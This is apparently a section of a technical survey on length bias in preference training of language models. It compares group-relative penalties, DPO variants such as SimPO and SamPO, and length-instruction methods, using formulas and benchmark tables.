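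The same arithmetic applies to learned rewards. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so some answers always fall below the average, however good they are, and the loss favors the longer ones among them. Liu and colleagues tested only checkable mathematics, but they found the same averaging of the loss in five public implementations of PPO, whose formula does not include it. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues had used, so the averaging may have contributed to the lengthening they measured in 2023. It was probably not the main cause, because PPO did not lengthen answers when Singhal and colleagues used a harmlessness reward model.

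### Penalties relative to the group

Group-based training also makes it possible to penalize length relative to the other answers to the same prompt, so a thorough explanation is compared with other explanations instead of with one-line replies. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, calls this approach group relative length control (GRLC). GRLC gives shorter answers in a group a bonus and longer ones a matching deduction, with separate coefficients for the model's reasoning and its final answer. An optional extra bonus goes to the shortest answers among those with top scores. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

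Li and colleagues multiply the reward instead of adding to it:

R′_i = R_i / (1 + α · len(y_i) / mean length in the group)

They call this group relative reward rescaling, or GR³. With α = 0.33, their setting, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. An answer with a reward near zero gains almost nothing from being short, whereas an additive penalty lets a policy make up for a bad answer by shortening it. In their own comparison, additive penalties lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

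Multiplication requires a meaningful zero, though, and Bradley–Terry rewards don't have one because only their differences matter. Suppose an answer of average length has a reward of 1 and one twice as long has a reward of 2. After rescaling, the longer answer leads by 1.20 to 0.75. Adding 10 points to every original reward wouldn't change the reward model's ranking, but after rescaling the shorter answer would lead by 8.27 to 7.23. When rewards are negative, the penalty favors longer answers. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a reference answer and pass the difference through the logistic function, which puts every reward between 0 and 1.

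*GIFT* (2025) divides a learned reward by the square root of the answer's length, so a negative reward would become less negative as the answer grew. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its answers ended up longer than GRPO's, at 4,291 tokens against 2,203. The two methods differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

GR³ did much better at holding length down. With a recent Skywork reward model, plain GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the length of its answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. GR³ reached 92.8 with 1,178 tokens. For a model half that size, GRPO nearly tripled answer length and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR³ raised the score to 44.1 with answers only slightly longer than before training. In these runs, at least, the policy could improve without the extra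 length.

### Should length be able to overturn the reward?

A later test of GR³ was less favorable. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, note that learned rewards for answers to the same prompt are often close together, so a modest length term can turn a positive advantage into a negative one. An invented group shows how this happens with α = 0.33:

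| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Advantage | Rescaled reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.80 | positive | 0.54 | negative |
| B | 400 | 0.78 | positive | 0.59 | positive |
| C | 400 | 0.76 | negative | 0.57 | negative |
| D | 200 | 0.74 | negative | 0.64 | positive |

Training now discourages the answer with the highest reward and encourages the one with the lowest. If A and B had been correct, with rewards of 1, and C and D wrong, with rewards of 0, no advantage would have changed sign. Weng and colleagues applied GR³ to stored groups of answers. With the original rewards, 11.7% of the advantages changed sign, compared with 0.3% after they converted the rewards to two values.

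Their alternative, QGLAS, first computes the advantages from the rewards alone and then adds a bonus:

A′_i = A_i + λ · h_i

The term h_i lies between 0 and 1. It is positive only for an answer that already has a positive advantage and is shorter than average among such answers, so no advantage can change sign. The strength λ increases as the rewards of the favored answers become more similar. In the example, A and B have positive advantages and average 500 tokens. B is shorter than that, so it gets a bonus, and the other three advantages don't change.

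Weng and colleagues compared the methods at settings that shortened responses by about the same amount. Each score is an average over three benchmarks for instruction following, hard prompts and creative writing.

| | Qwen3-4B: score | Qwen3-4B: tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: score | GLM-4.7-Flash: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| No length control | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
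| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

GR³ lost between a quarter and a third of the training gain here, although it lost none in the chat experiments of Li and colleagues. One likely reason is that training added less length to remove. In the earlier experiments, training roughly doubled the length of answers, and GR³ brought it back to about where it started. Here, training without length control added only about 10%, and GR³ cut responses to roughly a quarter below their original length, at which point a penalty is more likely to remove something useful.

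The token counts include the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, so policies with equal totals may still write answers of different lengths. The average also does not show the drop in instruction following. Training against the reward model lowered that score from 29.2 to 26.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 53.0 to 40.1 for GLM-4.7-Flash, and every form of length control lowered it slightly further.

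Weng and colleagues treat the reward model's ranking as the measure of quality, so they see every change of sign as damage. If the reward model has a length bias, some changes of sign are corrections. Suppose all four answers in the example are equally good, and A and B score higher only because they are longer. Then GR³ correctly stops rewarding A, while QGLAS still rewards it and doesn't help the 200-token answer. QGLAS can make a policy more concise among the answers that the reward model already scores highly, but it can't correct a bias toward padding that determines which answers score highly.

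GR³ and a per-token penalty can reverse an unjustified preference for a longer answer, but they don't distinguish it from a justified one. With a length penalty, the policy can still exploit the reward model's other flaws, and in one run the penalty made the policy express more confidence.

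## Length terms in direct preference optimization

DPO lengthens answers even though it has no separate reward model. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human preferences. Its answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data. Yet the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 80 tokens against 76 for Anthropic's dialogues and 38 against 35 for summaries of Reddit posts.

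### A reward summed over tokens

The DPO loss contains an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the policy makes an answer than the reference policy does. A language model writes one token at a time, so this reward is a sum with one term per token:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = β · Σ_t log[π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the t-th token and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

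Small changes per token add up in this sum of log-ratios. If the policy makes every token of a 400-token answer and a 100-token answer 1% more likely, the sums are about 4 and 1. Although the policy has learned nothing about content, this lowers the loss when the longer answer is chosen and raises it when the longer answer is rejected. Before training, every term is zero, so the loss doesn't favor either length, but during training the sum amplifies any length pattern in the labels.

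The policy also learns when to stop. Raising the probability of the next token in a chosen answer lowers the probability of ending the answer there. A chosen answer of 400 tokens pushes the policy toward continuing at 399 positions, while a rejected answer of 100 tokens pushes it toward stopping at only 99.

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the amplification directly. From UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, they drew 27,000 pairs in which the chosen answer was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter. Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks after DPO on the first set and 40.6 after DPO on the second. Its instruction-following scores were 37.9 and 6.0. When the researchers counted the same number of tokens from both answers, the averages were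 50.8 and 49.7. The two sets may also differ in content, but this change closed most of the gap without altering the data. The low scores on the second set suggest that the sum also amplifies a preference for short answers, although Lu and colleagues present the problem as a bias toward long ones.

Park and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that the policy exploits a length bias found only outside the training data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained policies wrote. Part of this correlation comes from how the reward is calculated, though. The implicit reward is based on a sum, over the tokens in an answer, of the log ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's. This log ratio is positive on average for tokens the policy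 samples, so the sum tends to grow with length, even if training changed only the tone of the answers.

### A cost per token in the loss

Park and colleagues derive their correction from the objective of reinforcement learning, to which they add a cost of α per token:

maximize E[r(x, y) − α · len(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the ordinary problem with r(x, y) − α · len(y) as the reward, so it has the same kind of solution:

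π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp[(r(x, y) − α · len(y)) / β] / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α · len(y) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. This leaves

L = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] + α · [len(y⁺) − len(y⁻)] )

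The annotators' choices reflect r, but the policy represents r minus the length penalty. The loss therefore has to add the penalty back before comparing the two answers, which is why α has a plus sign even though the objective subtracted the penalty.

With α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer starts with an advantage of 0.5, or a 62% chance of being preferred. The loss then pushes the policy toward this answer with a strength of 0.38, compared with 0.5 in standard DPO. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the strength is 0.62. The margin works like the discarded length component of a reward model, except that the developer sets its slope by hand. If annotators favored length by exactly 0.01 points per token, the policy would learn none of that preference, and with a larger α it would learn to write shorter answers.

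The regularized policies wrote answers only slightly longer than those of the starting model. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the answers that annotators had preferred. At the same β, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on the dialogues and lowered it slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Because GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, a steady win rate with much shorter answers is evidence for the method.

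Park and colleagues also compared policies at the same length. Standard DPO can keep answers short with a high β, which holds the policy close to the reference policy. Policies with a low β and a length penalty matched the answer length of standard DPO at β = 0.5, but their win rates were nearly 20% higher on the dialogues and nearly 15% higher on the summaries. So a length penalty controls length with less loss in win rate than a high β. The comparison doesn't show how a standard DPO policy with a low β would do if its answers were shorter.

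In a longer run on the dialogues, standard DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of an epoch (a full pass through the data). Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The regularized policy improved steadily over two epochs and ended with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO quickly exploits GPT-4's bias toward longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of a good answer.

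### Dividing by the number of tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the sum with an average and drop the reference policy:

r(x, y) = (β / len(y)) · log π(y | x)

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − γ )

The constant γ is a target margin by which the chosen answer should lead. A simple example shows why the average matters when there is no reference policy:

| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability per token | Sum | Average |
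|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 100 | −1.0 | −100 | −1.0 |
| Short | 50 | −1.2 | −60 | −1.2 |

Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers the sum. The short answer therefore has the higher sum, even though the long answer has the higher average per token. If annotators chose the long answer, training with a loss based on the sum would have to close a gap of 40 before the long answer ranked first. Meng and colleagues argue that this forces the policy to inflate the probabilities of long answers.

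Their results support this. When they removed the division, a Mistral model they had fine-tuned themselves wrote long, repetitive text. Its AlpacaEval answers grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters, and its LC win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. For the public chat version of Mistral, the LC win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1%, although the answers got slightly shorter.

DPO doesn't start with this deficit because the reference policy's log-probabilities cancel the policy's own. Meng and colleagues describe this as partial, implicit length normalization. The rank correlation between an answer's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 under SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 under DPO and 0.34 under standard SimPO.

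Developers can still divide DPO's log-ratio by length:

r(x, y) = (β / len(y)) · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

When Meng and colleagues tried this, it gave a clear benefit only to the first Mistral model, whose preference data had a strong length bias. It did not help the chat version, whose chosen and rejected answers were about equally long.

Length-normalized DPO has become common. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses it in the training setup of the open OLMo models. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) credits it with more concise answers and more stable training. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also uses it, but describes DPO as inherently length-normalized, which is not true of the loss that sums token log-probabilities.

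Dividing by length changes the scale of the reward, so β has to change too. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies the usual β by the median length of the training answers. With β = 0.05 and a median of 200 tokens, the new β is 10, and the normalized and original rewards agree when both answers have exactly 200 tokens. Without such an adjustment, a comparison of training with and without length normalization also changes how far the policy may drift from the reference policy. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), dividing by length significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The paper notes that the division effectively reduces β, so the lower scores may not be due to length normalization itself.

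### What the division leaves in place

*Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, describes training with the normalized loss and states that dividing by length removes the length bias. The division stops the reward from growing just because an answer has more tokens, but length still affects training.

An answer's average log-probability can rise as the answer gets longer. If the short answer in the example gained 50 predictable tokens with a log-probability of −0.2 each, its average would improve from −1.2 to −0.7, and it would overtake the long one. Averaging also leaves the preference labels unchanged, so if the chosen answers are usually longer, the policy can still lower its loss by favoring lists, elaboration or other features that come with length. As with GRPO, dividing by length gives each token of a long answer less weight, so training discourages long rejected answers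 less strongly than short ones.

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with standard DPO and with Park's length penalty. The table gives raw win rates on AlpacaEval and average lengths in characters.

| | DPO: raw | DPO: length | Penalty: raw | Penalty: length | SimPO: raw | SimPO: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, own fine-tuning | 12.5% | 1,477 | 12.8% | 1,335 | 20.8% | 1,868 |
| Mistral 7B, chat version | 24.9% | 1,808 | 24.5% | 1,784 | 34.8% | 2,193 |
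| Llama 3 8B, own fine-tuning | 15.5% | 1,585 | 14.4% | 1,529 | 20.3% | 1,795 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 37.9% | 1,883 | 37.8% | 1,854 | 40.5% | 1,825 |

SimPO's answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's in three of the four settings, so part of its lead in raw win rate may come from length. Its length-controlled (LC) win rates were also 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length because its LC win rate is consistently higher than its raw one. But in their results for the chat version of Mistral, the LC win rate was 32.1% and the raw one was 34.8%. An LC win rate above the raw one also mostly shows that the answers are shorter than the baseline's.

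The last row is the clearest comparison, because SimPO's answers were 3% shorter than DPO's and its win rate was still 2.6 points higher. But when Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to choose the training pairs for the same model, both methods had a win rate of 47.5%, and SimPO's remaining advantage was 11% shorter answers.

The length penalty shortened answers by 1% to 10% and barely changed the win rates. Neither the penalty nor SimPO prevented losses in mathematics. The chat version of Llama 3 solved 69% of GSM8K problems before this training, 50% after DPO, 44% with the length penalty and 51% with SimPO.

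Length normalization doesn't protect against errors in sparse data either. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct a case with three possible answers, in which a bad answer appears only once in the data and the annotator happens to prefer it, which occurs 27% of the time if that answer is one point worse than the alternative. They prove that DPO and SimPO can both then learn a clearly inferior policy, even if a good policy lies close to the reference policy. A policy could likewise learn from a few unlucky labels to pad its answers.

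### Counting equally many tokens

Lu and colleagues keep the sum but use the same number of tokens from both answers. Their method, SamPO, takes all the tokens of the shorter answer and a random sample of the same size from the longer one. If the chosen answer has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 50, each contributes 50 log-ratios. Averaged over the random draws, the difference between the two rewards is

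β · min(len(y⁺), len(y⁻)) · (average log-ratio of y⁺ − average log-ratio of y⁻)

This equals the difference used in length-normalized DPO multiplied by the length of the shorter answer, so β can stay on its usual scale. Sampling adds noise, and an update may leave out a token that decides whether an answer is correct. Lu and colleagues see an advantage in sampling over averaging, which smooths away the variation among tokens. They also tested a version that averages the log-ratios and then multiplies by the mean length of the two answers.

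All runs in this table used UltraFeedback and nearly the same training settings. Lengths are in tokens.

| | Tülu 2: LC | Tülu 2: raw | Tülu 2: length | Llama 3: LC | Llama 3: raw | Llama 3: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 5.1% | 262 | 22.9% | 22.6% | 421 |
| DPO | 15.0% | 10.7% | 372 | 23.2% | 23.3% | 422 |
| Length penalty | 13.4% | 7.5% | 250 | 27.4% | 24.0% | 377 |
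| SimPO | 7.8% | 5.2% | 336 | 31.3% | 26.8% | 375 |
| SamPO | 17.6% | 11.8% | 339 | 32.0% | 29.0% | 375 |
| Averaged and rescaled | 14.5% | 9.2% | 283 | – | – | – |

On Llama 3, the three length-controlled methods produced answers of almost the same average length, so length can't explain the differences in win rate among them. SamPO's raw win rate was five points higher than the length penalty's, a gap that is probably not due to chance. Its lead over SimPO was only 2.2 points, little more than the sampling error of a single win rate on AlpacaEval. All three methods had higher raw win rates than DPO with shorter answers, although the length penalty's lead was less than a point.

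On Tülu 2, the length penalty lowered both win rates compared with DPO, while SimPO won barely more often than the untrained model. SimPO's GSM8K score also fell from 41% to 30%, so the shared settings may have suited it badly. A Llama 3 policy released by SimPO's developers, trained on different preference data, reached a raw win rate of 39.7% in the same evaluation, 13 points above Lu's SimPO run. This difference is larger than any between the loss functions, which is consistent with the gains Huang and colleagues got from DPO by correcting only the rewards that ranked the answers.

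Lu and colleagues also trained a small Pythia model on the datasets that Park's team had used. On the dialogues, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens, against 250 for DPO. Where the preferred answer offered to provide some links, SimPO's policy replied only "Sure!". GPT-4 preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, against 74% for DPO's, so a high win rate did not rule out answers too short to be useful. SamPO's answers averaged 113 tokens and won 83% of the time. On the Reddit summaries, SamPO won more often than DPO, at 66% against 61%, but its summaries were 29% longer.

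Thirty annotators rated answers from a 72-billion-parameter model based on Qwen1.5 as acceptable or incorrect. The share of acceptable answers was 70% before training, 72% after DPO and 78% after SamPO. These results suggest that SamPO improves answer quality, but Lu and colleagues don't report answer lengths for this test, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from controlling length.

### Separating length normalization from other changes

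SimPO differs from DPO in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the division. For *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues broke DPO variants down into seven components and tested them separately on the chat version of Llama 3 8B. They then combined normalization with two other components. One blends the reference policy with SimPO's constant margin, and the other weights each pair by how uncertain the reference policy is about its answers. Two judges scored the results on AlpacaEval:

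| | LC, GPT-4 | Raw, GPT-4 | Raw, Llama 3 70B | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9% | 42.3% | 58.0% | 2,169 |
| DPO with length normalization | 44.3% | 42.4% | 58.9% | 1,942 |
| Full combination | 51.7% | 47.9% | 59.7% | 1,878 |
| Full combination without normalization | 45.7% | 42.4% | 58.0% | 2,108 |

Length normalization alone made answers 10% shorter without changing the raw win rate as judged by GPT-4. Combined with all the other components, it raised the raw win rate by 5.5 points with GPT-4 as the judge but by only 1.7 with Llama. The larger figure may overstate the value of normalization, because Zhao and colleagues tuned the other components with it already in place. They also tuned DPO and SimPO separately for three-epoch training runs. In that comparison, SimPO's answers were 19% shorter than DPO's, and its raw win rate was 0.6 points higher with GPT-4 as the judge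 and 1.7 points lower with Llama.

Length normalization shows no clearer advantage in raw win rate in comparisons from 2026. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results on the first version of AlpacaEval, which doesn't control for length. Length-normalized DPO scored 93.0%, 91.3% and 78.4% with three models, and standard DPO scored 94.7%, 91.7% and 79.6%. Adding a regularization term brought the normalized version close to standard DPO on two models and above it on the third. The comparison doesn't include answer lengths, so the slightly lower scores of length-normalized DPO could come from shorter answers.

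*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested SimPO without dividing by response length and found no collapse. A Mistral chat model reached a raw win rate of 38.2% and an LC win rate of 30.5%, compared with 19.7% and 19.1% in Meng's test. Its raw win rate was well above its LC win rate, which suggests that its answers were long. Meng's poor results may therefore have been partly due to the training settings.

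Park and colleagues varied β to compare methods at matched lengths, but few of these studies do the same. The evidence that normalization shortens answers while keeping about the same raw win rate is stronger than the evidence that it improves answers of a given length. SamPO's lead at equal length comes from a single set of runs by its own developers.

None of these losses accounts for how long an answer the user wants. Park's α applies the same per-token penalty whether the prompt asks for a detailed explanation or a date, and SimPO and SamPO adjust only for the lengths of the two answers in a pair. A policy can learn to follow a requested length only if the training prompts state one.

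## Stating length as an instruction

Many prompts have no single right length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues give the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff. A few sentences might suit a voice assistant, while someone at a laptop might want several pages. If the prompt also asks for at most 300 words, the reward model no longer has to infer the length the user wants, and a program can check whether an answer meets the limit by counting its words.

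### How well models keep to a limit

To test this, Yuan and colleagues start each AlpacaEval instruction with a sentence asking for an answer in N words or less. For each instruction, N is the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large gave without a limit. That answer is also the baseline, so the baseline always meets the limit. An answer over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a GPT-4 judge compares it with the baseline and sees the instruction without the length limit.

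| | Mean words, no limit | Mean words, with limit | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 277 | 187 | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 282 | 180 | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 219 | 183 | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Mistral Large | 223 | 158 | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3 70B | 302 | 154 | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 303 | 145 | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |

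The last column divides the win rate by the share of answers within the limit, which leaves out the automatic losses. GPT-4 Turbo shortened its answers by a third, but half were still too long. Llama 3 70B had the highest win rate because it mostly kept to the limit, although GPT-4o won more often when its answers were within the limit. The comparison in the last column is rough because the models may have met the limit on different instructions.

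### Training on pairs with a stated limit

Yuan and colleagues then built preference data with length limits in the prompts, for a method they call length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT). They started from ordinary preference pairs, dropped those whose answers differed in length by fewer than 10 words, and made two new pairs from each of the rest. In one, the limit was 10 words above the length of the longer answer, so both answers met it. In the other, it was a random number between the two lengths, so only the shorter answer met it.

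| Original pair | Stated limit | Preferred under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen 200 words, rejected 120 | 210 | the chosen answer, as before |
| Chosen 200 words, rejected 120 | 150 | the rejected answer |
| Chosen 120 words, rejected 200 | 210 | the chosen answer, as before |
| Chosen 120 words, rejected 200 | 150 | the chosen answer, as before |

The preference reverses only in the second row, where the chosen answer breaks the limit. The method produced 5,954 new pairs from 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs. The chosen answer was longer in 1,894 of the remaining original pairs, so the rules should produce 1,894 reversals. The paper reports 1,083, which is its count of pairs with a shorter chosen answer and looks like a mistake.

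The team trained policies with DPO on the original and new pairs combined, and compared them with DPO policies trained on the original pairs alone.

| | Over the limit: DPO | Over the limit: LIFT | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: LIFT | Win rate within the limit: DPO | Win rate within the limit: LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 65.8% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 13.6% | 13.5% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 15.1% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% | 12.2% | 14.6% |
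| Llama 3 8B, base | 58.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 11.1% | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, chat version | 7.1% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 25.6% | 27.0% | 26.4% |

LIFT greatly reduced violations of the length limit. Win rates rose mostly because fewer answers lost automatically. Answers that met the limit won about as often as before. Park's length penalty, which does not depend on the limit in the prompt, lowered violations for the base version of Llama 2 only to 45%, even at its stronger setting.

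A policy could also do well on this test by ignoring the number and writing briefly whenever it sees a limit. The training data would encourage this, since the shorter answer wins 68% of the pairs with a limit. Two results suggest that LIFT policies do use the number. When the team multiplied the limits by factors as low as 0.1, which put nearly all of them below 50 words, LIFT's violation rate stayed under 10%, while ordinary DPO's rose to almost 100%. For one question, a LIFT policy wrote 12, 31 and 70 words under limits of 20, 40 and 80.

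### Comparing one answer under two prompts

A reward model's scores can depend on length without reflecting whether an answer meets a stated length limit. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained six ordinary reward models on OpenAssistant pairs and tested them on two versions of the same answer, only one of which met the limit in the prompt. The models gave that version the higher score about half the time, which is the rate expected by chance.

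These reward models hardly used the prompt. When the researchers replaced every prompt with "empty prompt", the models still scored the same answer higher in 88% to 92% of pairs. Their accuracy on the original prompts was only 56% to 64%, and always picking the longer answer would have scored 60%. The pairs were difficult because each contained the answers people had ranked first and second.

Cai and colleagues first tried LIFT-plus, which adds minimum lengths to LIFT. The reward models quickly got better at identifying whether an answer met a limit, but worse at picking the better answer when no limit applied. Cai and colleagues attribute the decline to the reversed preferences, where the answer with worse content is labeled as preferred. These pairs are in effect mislabeled until the reward model has learned to take limits into account.

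Their own method, the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model, avoids reversals by holding the answer fixed and changing the prompt. Each original pair gives two comparisons:

- For the chosen answer y⁺, they add a limit that y⁺ breaks, which gives the prompt x₁. The answer should score higher under the original prompt x than under x₁.
- For the rejected answer y⁻, they add a limit that y⁻ meets, which gives the prompt x₂. The answer should score higher under x₂ than under x.

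Suppose y⁺ has 200 words and y⁻ has 120. Under a 150-word limit, y⁺ loses points because it is too long, and y⁻ gains points because it fits. This requires no rewriting by a language model, unlike the matched pairs of Kim and colleagues.

The Bradley–Terry formula now gives the probability that one prompt suits an answer better than another prompt does:

P(x preferred to x₁ | y⁺) = σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x₁, y⁺))

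P(x₂ preferred to x | y⁻) = σ(R(x₂, y⁻) − R(x, y⁻))

The loss is

L_Rc = −E[log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x₁, y⁺))] − λ · E[log σ(R(x₂, y⁻) − R(x, y⁻))]

where λ sets the weight of the second comparison. The reward-model version, Rc-RM, trains on these comparisons together with the original preference pairs, so it still learns which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

### The version for DPO

For the DPO version, Rc-DPO, Cai and colleagues write an objective in which the answer is given and the policy chooses the prompt:

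maximize E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π(x | y) ‖ π_ref(x | y))

The solution has the usual form, and solving it for the reward gives

R(x, y) = β · log[π*(x | y) / π_ref(x | y)] + β · log Z(y)

Unlike in ordinary DPO, Z depends on the answer here, and it cancels because both prompts share an answer.

A language model doesn't directly provide π(x | y), the probability of a prompt given its answer. But π(x | y) = π(x, y) / π(y), and π(y) also cancels. The reward in the loss can therefore use the joint probability of the prompt and the answer:

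r(x, y) = β · log[π(x, y) / π_ref(x, y)]

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x₁, y⁺)) − log σ(r(x₂, y⁻) − r(x, y⁻))

The joint probability is π(x) · π(y | x), so the loss also trains the policy on the probability of the prompt itself, which teaches it nothing about answering. The first comparison makes the wording of a length limit less likely and the second makes it more likely, so these effects should partly cancel.

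### Does recognizing a limit remove the bias?

Cai and colleagues suggest that reward models acquire a length bias without learning to measure length. If training made length explicit, a reward model could use length in its scores when the prompt mentions it and ignore it otherwise.

LIFT-plus is evidence against the simplest form of this argument, because its reward models learned to recognize length limits but still favored longer answers when no limit was stated. The researchers rewrote answers at three lengths with the same meaning, and the models gave the longer versions higher scores. This is expected because the method leaves the original pairs unchanged. In the data Yuan and colleagues used, the longer answer won 64% of the original pairs that differed by at least 10 words.

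The response-conditioned loss doesn't directly penalize a length bonus either. If a reward contains a bonus b(len(y)), both sides of each comparison include it, because the answer is the same:

[R(x, y) + b(len(y))] − [R(x₁, y) + b(len(y))] = R(x, y) − R(x₁, y)

The bonus cancels, so these comparisons neither reward nor discourage it. Any reduction in bias must come indirectly, from what the reward model learns in order to rank the prompts.

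The measured reduction is still large. For each test pair, Cai and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write two new pairs with the same content. The better answer is longer in one pair and shorter in the other, so judging by length alone scores 50%.

| Accuracy | Ordinary | ODIN | Rc-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B, base | 59.1% | 56.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B, chat version | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
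| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 54.3% | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat version | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 59.0% | 60.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

Rc-RM's scores also changed least across the three lengths of the same answer. This is the more direct evidence of a smaller length bias, provided GPT-4o preserved the answer's meaning.

The gains in accuracy are larger than a smaller length bias would lead one to expect. Rc-RM was right more often on this balanced test than the ordinary reward models had been on the original pairs, where a preference for length helped them. It seems to have learned more about content. The way Cai and colleagues chose the limits may explain this. A chosen answer always breaks its limit and a rejected one always meets it, so a reward model can rank every comparison correctly without counting words:

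| | No limit | With its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | 1 | 0 |
| Rejected answer | −1 | 0 |

These invented scores satisfy both halves of the loss. To produce them, the reward model must tell good answers from bad ones, but give every answer the same score when a length limit is stated. The extra comparisons would then train the model further to recognize quality.

An experiment with half the data is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. When the reward model was trained on only one of the two kinds of comparison, its accuracy on the balanced test fell to between 50% and 59%, and its accuracy at recognizing limits was 33% to 46%. A model trained only on the comparisons for chosen answers gave answers lower scores whenever the prompt contained a limit, even if the answers met it. Training on both kinds rules out that shortcut, but not the one in the table.

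The shortcut can't be the full explanation if, as Cai and colleagues report, their method also improves adherence to stated limits. With the scores in the table, all answers to a prompt that states a limit would get the same score. Adding chosen answers that meet their limits and rejected ones that break them would remove the shortcut and show how much of the gain depended on it.

### The resulting policies

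Cai and colleagues compared DPO policies with the models those policies were trained from, using AlpacaEval instructions without length limits. The table shows how often each policy gave the better answer, and its average answer length.

| | DPO: wins | DPO: length | Length penalty: wins | Length penalty: length | LIFT-plus: wins | LIFT-plus: length | Rc-DPO: wins | Rc-DPO: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
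| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 33.5% | 517 | 40.4% | 583 | 31.7% | 184 | 45.4% | 208 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat version | 28.4% | 261 | 34.2% | 235 | 25.7% | 196 | 44.6% | 228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 46.3% | 436 | 49.1% | 466 | 40.2% | 158 | 58.1% | 202 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 42.5% | 248 | 42.6% | 216 | 47.9% | 154 | 64.3% | 205 |

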